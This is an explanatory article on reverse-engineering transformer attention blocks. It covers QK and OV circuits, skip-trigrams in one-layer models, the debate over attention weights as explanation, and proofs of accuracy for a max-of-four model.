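# Reverse-engineering attention blocks: what one layer computes and how stacked layers may combine

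## What an attention block computes and how its role is established

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. An attention block is the part of the network that moves information between positions. Reverse-engineering an attention block means working out from the trained network which earlier positions the block draws on, what it carries over from them and how this affects the prediction. Researchers can answer these questions quite exactly in small models, but they usually settle for less complete or less exact answers in large ones.

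*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture for translation, with one stack of layers to encode the source sentence and another to produce the target sentence. GPT-type language models keep only the second stack, the decoder.

### From token to prediction

The network starts by looking up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table that covers its vocabulary. The attention formula itself does not depend on word order, so designers have to encode position separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each embedding. Many newer models instead rotate the vectors inside the attention block by an angle that depends on position (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods).

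Each layer then has two sublayers, an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Neither replaces the vector at a position. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The running total at each position is the residual stream. The MLP applies the same function to each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) then turns the logits into probabilities. These formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step, as does most interpretability work.

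Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021, Anthropic) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream does no processing of its own. The final vector is the embedding plus the output of every sublayer, so one can ask how much each term added to a given logit. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. To simplify the mathematics, they worked mainly with attention-only models, which have no MLPs.

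### One head, step by step

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. The original transformer had vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per block, each working in 64 dimensions. A head has four weight matrices, and training fixes all four. For a destination position $i$ and a source position $j$, three of them produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

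The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps the scores moderate. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so in 64 dimensions a typical raw score has a magnitude of around 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores much larger than this push the softmax into a region where training barely changes anything.

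Next comes the causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ is later than $i$. Without it the network could look up the very token it is supposed to predict. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the attention pattern $A$. The head then mixes the values according to the pattern, and the fourth matrix maps the mixture back into the residual stream:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

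Suppose the destination is the third token and its scores for the three positions are 0, 0 and ln 2. For simplicity, let each value be a single number.

| Source position | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |

Dividing the exponentials by their sum, 4, gives the weights, and the mixture is 2. Only differences between scores matter, so scores of 5, 5 and 5 + ln 2 would give the same weights. If the third score rises to ln 6, the weights become 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75, and the mixture falls to 0. Positions 1 and 2 lose half their weight even though their own scores have not changed.

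Whatever the network's weights, the entries of the attention pattern are never negative, and the entries for each destination sum to one. The mixture is therefore a weighted average, which in the example must lie between −2 and 8. A head cannot subtract a position's value by giving it a negative weight. A minus sign has to come from the value and output matrices, which treat every source position alike, or from a second head with the opposite sign. A head also cannot count directly, because three identical values have the same average as thirty.

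A head also cannot attend to nothing. The closest it can come is to put its weight on a position with a small value vector, which may partly explain why trained models often place a large share of attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across one while measuring how attention falls off with distance. Average attention in Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B jumped at a distance of exactly 100 tokens to about 3.7 times its level at distance 5, because their sampling made that distance coincide with the start of the text. They left the jump out of their analysis.

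### Two circuits in every head

Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step of a block differently: join the heads' results end to end, then multiply by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one slice per head and show that the product equals a sum,

$$\text{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_h W_O^h\, r_i^h,$$

where $r_i^h$ is head $h$'s mixture of values at position $i$. So the heads of one block do not interact with each other at all. Each adds its own term.

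Within a head, the four matrices only ever matter in pairs. Substituting the definitions back in gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The first product is the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends. The second is the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the destination once it attends somewhere. Nobody would run a model this way, since the combined matrices are far larger than the originals, but for analysis the individual queries and keys drop out and two objects with separate jobs remain. Both have limited rank: in the original transformer each is a 512 by 512 matrix that can pass on at most 64 independent directions.

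In the first layer, $x_j$ is just the embedding of token $j$ with its position, so multiplying the two circuits by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives tables with one entry for each pair of tokens. Path expansion does this for a whole model. In later layers, $x_j$ also contains the outputs of earlier heads, which can change a later head's queries, keys or values (Q-, K- and V-composition).

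The split also suggests a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record every head's attention pattern, and then run the model again with those patterns frozen. An attention block is non-linear only in how it forms its pattern, so freezing the patterns makes an attention-only model a linear function of its input tokens, and each token's contribution to each logit is a term in a sum.

Freezing the attention pattern leaves out why the model produced that pattern, which can be most of the explanation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier analysis with frozen patterns had traced the answer to the first "Sally", which is correct but doesn't explain why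 the model attended to that token rather than another. The researchers wrote the residual stream at each position as a sum of "features", directions that an auxiliary network extracts and that people can label by looking at what activates them. Because the attention score is linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector, it becomes a sum over pairs of features. The important heads responded to names in general and, more strongly, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names.

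Their method explains scores, but a weight depends on all the competing scores together, as the ln 6 example shows. They say they have no automatic way yet to identify which competing positions mattered.

### Kinds of evidence

Looking at attention patterns is the easiest method and a good source of hypotheses. A pattern shows the source position but not what moves from it. For example, if the value at position 3 in the table were 0, half of the attention would still go to that token, even though it would contribute nothing.

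Reading the weights is more general than testing individual prompts, because $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ apply to every possible input. But it is difficult in practice. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues add that a near-zero weight can mislead, since another head may already do the same job. Above the first layer, the tables no longer map tokens to tokens, so the analyst must first know what earlier layers have put into the residual stream.

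In probing, a researcher records residual-stream vectors on many inputs and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict some quantity from them, such as the state of a game or the grammatical number of a subject. Success on fresh inputs shows that the quantity is easy to read from the activations at that layer, but not that anything downstream uses it. A powerful probe may compute the quantity itself from information about the raw tokens, so careful studies run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may encode it non-linearly.

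Testing a causal claim about a component requires changing it. Ablation does this by removing the component and measuring how much performance drops. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the two usual forms. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which makes it less likely that later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. One study covered in the review tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. But a head can appear unimportant because another head does the same work, so that removing either one alone does almost no harm, and in some models later heads compensate for a missing one. Ablation therefore shows whether the output depends on a head, given the rest of the network, but reveals little about what the head computes.

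Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Mary", then copy a single head's output from the second run into the first and check whether the prediction moves from "Sally" to "Mary". If it does, that output carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the model uses it to make its prediction. The finding applies to that contrast, and a different pair of prompts may identify different heads. A head that passes this test may also only be relaying what an earlier component computed.

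The most demanding kind of evidence is a prediction made before the model is trained. When researchers know exactly how the training data are generated, they can sometimes derive the attention pattern a good solution should have, given that attention weights are non-negative and sum to one, and then train a model and compare. A formula with no free constants can't be adjusted to fit the observed weights, as an explanation devised afterwards can, and it is unlikely to match them across many settings by luck. Still, two theories may predict the same pattern, and fitting a constant afterwards somewhat weakens the evidence. For now, the method also works only for tasks simple enough to solve on paper.

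### The dispute over attention weights

Before most of these methods were common, many papers displayed attention weights as a heatmap over the input and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mainly used BiLSTMs rather than transformers. These are recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, and theirs had one attention layer on top.

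"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. Neither held reliably. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on a newsgroup task. For one negative review, the original attention singled out the word "waste", but an alternative pattern constructed to single out "was" left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's attention weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. There, disturbing the attention on positive cases did change the prediction.

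Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the second experiment. They argued that the network computes attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of its parameters, so swapping in arbitrary weights for one input at a time shows nothing about what a coherent model would do. They also held that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

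They backed this up with experiments. First they fixed the attention to be uniform and retrained. On two news datasets performance hardly changed (an F1 score of 0.960 against 0.964 on one), so results on those tasks are little evidence about attention either way. Then they trained adversary models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. Such models exist, which supports Jain and Wallace, but their attention patterns differed less from the original than the patterns found separately for each input. Finally they used the various patterns as weights in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with uniform weights and only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The learned patterns therefore contained real information about which words matter, at least on three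 of the four datasets. On the fourth, another set of hospital notes, the adversary's weights did just as well.

Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. An explanation can be plausible, meaning it makes sense to a reader, or faithful, meaning it describes what the model actually did. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought heatmaps could provide plausible explanations but agreed that researchers who want faithful ones should hesitate to use them. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained-adversary method failed to produce different patterns on question answering and inference tasks. This may mean that fewer alternative patterns give similar predictions on those tasks, or just that the search was poor. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still called the results inconclusive.

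Two newer studies examine this question in transformer language models. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to predict how much worse a model's answer would get if they deleted a given part of the prompt. Attention averaged over all heads predicted this badly for some models. So they learned one coefficient per head, using actual deletions as the training signal, and the weighted sum then did about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new prompt. This evidence suggests that attention weights carry information about influence, but that some heads carry far more of it than others and the researchers had to intervene on the prompt to identify them.

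Dangal and Shakya instead changed the attention itself, adding a constant to the scores of function words such as "the" and "of" in every head of four models. At the strongest setting, this raised attention to those words by 16 to 24 per cent. The change had no effect on GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, seemed to harm LLaMA-3.2-3B, and helped at some distances and hurt at others in OPT-1.3B. They conclude that average attention describes a model's behaviour but does not cause it. The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. They ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds and confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Changing every head at once also gives little evidence about any single head.

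When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered the correlation because its vector at each word already mixes in the other words, so attention to a position is no longer attention to the word at that position. The same mixing affects transformer layers above the first. In the first layer, a weight on position $j$ is a weight on token $j$, which is a large part of why single-layer models are so much easier to reverse-engineer.

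### Updates along the sequence and along depth

Many tasks require a running state: the score in a game, or the current position of a piece. A recurrent network keeps one in the obvious way. It holds a state $h$ and updates it at every token, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, so after three tokens it has computed

$$h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3).$$

This is an update along the sequence, and each step has to wait for the one before.

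A transformer layer computes the queries, keys and values of all positions at the same time, from the layer's input. Position 3 therefore cannot use the layer's output at position 2 until the next layer. Vaswani and colleagues presented this parallelism as the main advantage over recurrent layers, which need a number of sequential steps that grows with the number of tokens $n$. A self-attention layer needs a constant number, so training runs much faster on parallel hardware. However, a single layer cannot run a chain of $n updates in which each depends on the one before.

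Some recurrences do not need the chain. Take $h_t = \tfrac12 h_{t-1} + \tfrac12 x_t$. Written out, this is

$$h_3 = \tfrac12 x_3 + \tfrac14 x_2 + \tfrac18 x_1 + \tfrac18 h_0.$$

The coefficients are positive and sum to one, so a single head can use them as attention weights. If a start token supplies $h_0$, the head can produce the same answer in one step with scores of ln 4, ln 2, 0 and 0, without computing $h_1$ or $h_2$.

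Other recurrences do not flatten like this. For example, a lift might serve floors 0 to 2, start at 0 and ignore any command that would take it past either end. After "up, up, up, down" it is at floor 1, but after "down, up, up, up" it is at floor 2. The order matters because the effect of "down" depends on where the lift is when the command arrives. In the first layer, a score depends only on the two tokens involved and their positions, so it cannot depend on the floor, which nothing has computed yet. The attention block therefore cannot compute the floor directly, though on short sequences an MLP after it might learn enough special cases to succeed.

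The alternative is to update along depth. At each further layer, every position can use what the previous layer computed at earlier positions to revise its own residual stream. Each position gets as many updates as there are layers, regardless of the text's length. Reproducing the recurrence at one token per layer would take as many layers as there are tokens, so a model that handles long sequences correctly has to combine updates in an order that needs fewer layers.

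When a transformer generates text one token at a time, its output comes back as input, so it can carry a state forward in the visible words. Within a layer, a new position still uses keys and values that earlier positions computed from that layer's input, never from its output. So even when a probe recovers the correct state at every position, the state did not pass from each token to the next within a layer. The probe does not show how the layers computed the state.

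## One attention layer trained on text

Elhage and colleagues started with the smallest language models they could define and added one component at a time. Their one-layer model has an embedding, one attention block and an unembedding, but no MLP. They trained it on text that included code and markup, then multiplied its weight matrices together to get matrices whose rows and columns each correspond to a token. They called this procedure the path expansion trick, and much of the later work on attention circuits builds on it.

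### The bigram table

Without the attention block, the current token's vector goes straight from the embedding matrix $W_E$ to the unembedding matrix $W_U$. If $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else, this zero-layer model computes

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i.$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a column for every current token and a row for every possible next token. The model's only input is the current token, so at best it can learn bigram frequencies, which are how often each token follows each other token. If every entry were the logarithm of the matching frequency, the softmax would reproduce the frequencies exactly. For example, if "Obama" follows "Barack" 90 per cent of the time, the entry for that pair would be ln 0.9. A trained table only approximates these values. If the vectors have 512 numbers, a table of 50,000 by 50,000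 tokens has rank 512 at most.

The word "unembedding" suggests that $W_U$ reverses $W_E$. It shouldn't, because the model would then predict that every token repeats itself.

### Thirteen terms

With the attention block added, the unembedding acts separately on the embedding and on each head's output:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

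For a model with 12 heads, this is an exact sum of 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. The direct path still moves no information between positions, so it can only contribute a bigram table. This table differs from the zero-layer model's because the heads now predict part of what follows each token. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often helps with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack Obama".

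The product in brackets is the head's expanded OV table. Each entry is how much attending to a given source token raises or lowers the logit of a given next token. The attention pattern $A^h$ comes from the expanded QK table, $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, which holds a score for each pair of tokens.

### Reading the tables as skip-trigrams

Together the two tables link three tokens: a source somewhere earlier in the text, the destination (the current token) and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram. To find one, they fix a source token, then use the largest QK entries to find destinations and the largest OV entries to find next tokens. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of notes on their paper, gives an example with the source "perfect". The destinations "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" attend strongly to it, and the largest OV entries are for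 "perfect", followed by "super", "absolute" and "pure". If "perfect" appeared earlier in a review and the current token is "looks", this head makes "perfect" more likely to come next.

Some entries make sense only to someone who knows the subject or the tokeniser:

| Source | Destination | Next token | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | Start of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament |
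| "lambda" | dollar sign and backslash | "lambda" | A LaTeX command for the Greek letter |
| "nbsp" | ">&" | "nbsp" | The HTML code for a non-breaking space |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | A name that the tokeniser has split |

The last row results from how tokenisers handle spaces. They usually attach a space to the front of a word, so " Ralph" in mid-sentence is one token, but the same name straight after an opening quotation mark has no space and becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in repairing such splits. This is the closest one layer comes to an induction head, a two-layer mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

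A few heads attend mainly by position. One attends to the current token or the one before it, largely regardless of what those tokens are.

Elhage and colleagues picked many of their printed examples because they were interesting, but they also published unselected lists of the largest entries. Neither the examples nor the lists show how much of the model's accuracy comes from entries that a person can understand.

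### Measuring copying

In most of the examples, the head copies tokens. It attends to a token and raises that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK table limits this copying to places where the token could plausibly come next. To count copying heads without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the expanded OV table.

An eigenvector of a table $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Here $v$ is a weighted mixture of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. An eigenvector might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones. Each group would then raise its own members and lower the other group's. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as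 negative ones, so a strong excess of positive eigenvalues suggests that training has produced copying. A convenient score, which Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes out, is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure copying on a scale from −1 to 1, where a random matrix should score near 0. By this measure, they judged 10 of the 12 heads in one model to be copying to a significant degree, and they reached the same conclusion from reading the largest entries.

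Positive eigenvalues still do not prove copying. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with source tokens as columns and next tokens as rows:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1, the highest possible. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but not that every token does. Elhage and colleagues also considered using the diagonal itself, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. They were not sure any of these measures was right, partly because copying has no sharp boundary. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words,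 which helps predict pronouns and verb endings but does not repeat any token.

### The factoring error

A head's contribution for a source $a$, destination $b$ and next token $c$ is a product of two numbers:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

The first factor is the attention from $b$ to $a$, which takes no account of the next token. The second is the OV entry, which takes no account of the destination. Suppose a head is to learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Let "in" give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 and let "at" give it 0.4, and let the OV entries for "keep" be 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then adds the following to the logits:

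| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and no choice of numbers avoids this. Both attention weights and both OV entries must be positive to raise the two correct phrases, and the increases for the two wrong phrases are products of the same four numbers. The ratio between the increases for "mind" and "bay" is also the same after "in" and "at", so a head that raises "mind" more than "bay" after "in" also does so after "at".

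The direct path can correct some of this by making "bay" less likely after every "in" and "mind" less likely after every "at". But it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier, and an earlier "keep" still makes "in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and saw them often, though they think the model probably gains on balance. They did not measure how much the bugs reduce accuracy. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes the error to attention scores involving only pairs of tokens, and proposes an architecture that also scores three tokens at once.

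Ordinary models can also avoid the error by using a second head. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. These skip-trigrams shared a source but needed different outputs for different destinations, as the "keep" phrases do. When there were more of them than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which a network stores more items than it has separate components by overlapping them.

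Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out how a model with two heads does it. In terms of the "keep" example, with "in" as the current token:

| | "keep" came earlier | no "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | attends to "in", adds 4 to "mind" | attends to "in", adds 4 to "mind" |
| Head 1 | attends to "keep", adds nothing | attends to "in", subtracts 4 from "mind" |
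| Sum | +4 | 0 |

The same two heads can handle "at" and "bay" this way too, without confusing the phrases. Head 0 attends to the current token, so its OV table receives the destination token, which an OV table usually does not. Two heads are enough to handle many such skip-trigrams without error. Trained models were less tidy, with the skip-trigrams divided between the heads. After this, the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right description.

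Head 1's purpose is to let "keep" make "mind" more likely, but its OV table has no entry for "keep" and has an entry by which "in" makes "mind" less likely. Anyone who interpreted this head alone would therefore misunderstand what it does.

### Competition between source tokens

Head 1 works because its attention weights must sum to one, so attending to "keep" takes weight away from "in". Elhage and colleagues mention in passing that a head's pattern depends on every token up to the current one, but a list of skip-trigrams describes each source token's effect separately. Suppose the exponential of the score is 30 for "keep" and 1 for every other token. With 10 other tokens in the text, "keep" gets 30/40 of the attention, and an OV entry of 4 adds 3 to the logit. With 270 others, "keep" gets 30/300 and adds 0.4, although the table entries are the same.

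A token with a very high attention score and an empty OV column could switch the skip-trigram off, removing the contribution of "keep" when "keep" is present and doing nothing when it isn't. A one-layer model can therefore compute things that a sum of separate skip-trigrams cannot, because in such a sum a given token changes a logit by the same amount whatever else the text contains.

Adhikari looked for this extra ability in a trained model. The task was a simplified version of completing "When John and Mary … John gave … to" with "Mary". Each input has two different names, then one of them again, then a marker, and the model must produce the name that appeared only once. Six names give 60 possible sequences. An attention-only model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent, while the same model with two heads was always right.

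Skip-trigrams can solve the task if their entries depend on position, although Adhikari takes it as known that they cannot. If the entries ignore position, a name's logit rises or falls steadily with the number of times the name occurs. This fails because the right name occurs once and needs a higher logit than both the names that occur twice and the names that don't occur at all. If the entries can depend on position, an easy solution is to add 2 for a name in either of the first two places and subtract 1 for a name in the third. The right name then scores 2, the repeated one 1 and the absent ones 0. Two heads can apply these entries, but a single head cannot, because it cannot add in one place and subtract in another.

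The trained model did something similar. Its first head divided its attention about equally between the first two places and had only positive OV eigenvalues. Its second head put half its attention on the third place and produced an output that pointed mostly towards the right name and away from the wrong one. It still had a copying score of 0.55, which is another reason not to rely on the score alone.

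Adhikari also reports that the second head gives the rest of its attention to whichever of the first two names is the right answer. This can be true only on average over many names, because for a given pair in a given order, the third place does not affect the scores of the first two or the ratio between their weights. The experiment demonstrates well that two heads can divide a job, but it is weaker evidence that attention goes beyond skip-trigrams.

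### Whether anyone understands the model

Elhage and colleagues said they understood one-layer models in the way one might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. Every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens, and they wrote, "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery". But nobody could hold the whole model in their head, because each of the 12 heads has two tables of about 2.5 billion entries, or some 60 billion entries in total.

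QK entries for different destination tokens are also not comparable, because only the differences between one destination's scores affect its attention. The entries are hard to interpret individually too, since heads can stand in for one another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an example from a two-layer network whose second-layer heads copy by skip-trigrams. On average, these heads put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token. Sharpening one head's attention improved its performance when the other heads were removed, but often made the complete network worse.

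The comparison with a linear regression is somewhat generous, since it holds only when the attention patterns are frozen. The tables contain everything needed to compute the output, but one cannot work out an entry's effect without knowing what else is likely to be in the text. Later researchers studying arithmetic models tested their understanding more strictly, by how short a formal proof of the model's accuracy they could write.

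### Where the entries come from

A newer approach tries to derive the tables from the training text. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied attention-only models with one head per layer and calculated what the first steps of training do to weights that start near zero. Such a model at first gives every token in a vocabulary of size $|V|$ the same probability, $1/|V|$. Training then pushes each logit in proportion to the gap between the observed frequency and this guess, so the direct path from current token $i$ to next token $j$ grows in proportion to

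$$B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{|V|}\right).$$

This is a bigram table with larger entries for common tokens, because they appear more often in the training text. The logarithms in the zero-layer solution do not include this frequency factor.

Two more statistics of the text give the early OV table. One, $\Phi$, records which words tend to appear anywhere before a given word. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the words it links to "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "fish" itself. The other, $\Sigma = B^\top B$, links words that tend to follow the same words, such as "they" and "she". Leaving out constants, and writing $x_j$ for the token at position $j$ as a row vector, the early one-layer model computes

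$$\text{logits}_i \approx x_i B + \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j\, \Phi^\top \Sigma.$$

If the head attends to "pond", $\Phi^\top$ maps it to words that tend to come later in texts about ponds, and $\Sigma$ spreads the effect to words that can replace them. The QK table grows to favour sources whose OV entries already help predict what follows the current token.

Im and colleagues checked the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are the same up to scale. At a low learning rate, it stayed above 0.998 throughout. At a rate ten times higher, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, but the model was still poor, with uncertainty equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally likely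 words instead of 3,000. The theory also gives every layer the same weights to begin with, so it does not cover what later layers learn to do with the output of earlier ones. $B$, $\Phi$ and $\Sigma$ explain where the entries come from, but each is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, so there is not much less to read.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) provides other evidence that deeper models begin this way. It describes two-layer attention-only models that behave first like a zero-layer model and then like a one-layer model before they diverge from both.

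It is less clear how far skip-trigrams describe a fully trained deep model. In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for single attention layers of an 18-layer transformer. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which could move one piece of information using any combination of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also expected to find many narrow attention behaviours that move one piece of information, like skip-trigrams, and a few broad ones that move many, like general copying. To test this, they grouped the features that used the heads in the same proportions. The group sizes varied smoothly, with no gap between narrow and broad, so skip-trigrams did not stand out as a separate class in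 that model.

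## One-layer models trained on arithmetic

Researchers know the correct answer to every input in an arithmetic task and can often run the model on all possible inputs. An explanation therefore has to account for everything the model does, not just a few interesting table entries. An attention block alone can find the largest number in a short list. Models trained to add two numbers modulo a prime also use an MLP, and researchers disagree about how much the attention block contributes.

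### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 models to output the largest number in a list of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and gave its answer at the last position. On average the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible lists.

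As with skip-trigrams, the weights multiply out to a QK table and an OV table, but here each table has only 64 rows and columns. In the QK table, a number's score depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the number at the last position. Each step up in size adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. The OV table copies the attended number, so attending to a number raises its logit by about 22 more than it raises the average other logit.

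For the list 12, 5, 40, 37, these figures give 40 about 98 per cent of the attention and 37 nearly all the rest. The margin is smaller when the largest numbers are close. In the list 39, 39, 40, 39, the single 40 gets 53 per cent and the three 39s together get 47 per cent, so the logit for 40 is ahead by only about 1.5. The direct path's entries are typically about 2.5 in size, so in principle they could reverse such a result. The slope is only just steep enough for lists of four, because four 39s would together get more attention than one 40.

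The OV table reliably copies only numbers above about 6, but only about 1 in 7,000 random lists consists entirely of smaller numbers. The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the position-dependent part of the scores, accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

### Proof length as a test of an explanation

Gross and colleagues then used this account to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the model's weights. They measured each proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

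| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, since it runs every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The split into QK, OV and direct path | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Scores that rise with size, and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks triples of numbers instead of all lists of four. This is enough because a head's output is a weighted average, so the model can fail on a list only if it also fails on a simpler list, made from the same numbers, that contains just the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The sub-cubic proof avoids checking individual triples. Because scores depend almost only on size, it can treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assume that the most harmful one is present.

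Wherever the account leaves something open, the proof has to assume the worst case. The drop from 99.92 to 70.2 per cent comes from these assumptions, not from the model making more mistakes than expected.

A proof's length and its guarantee need to be considered together, since a guarantee of 0 per cent takes no work. If two proofs give the same guarantee, the shorter one derives more of the behaviour from the explanation. When the lengths are equal, a higher guarantee suggests that the explanation fits the model better. Gross and colleagues found some support for this link between guarantee and fit. Models whose QK table was closer to a single rising pattern got higher guarantees from the same kind of proof, although in the clearest case this explained only about 41 per cent of the variance.

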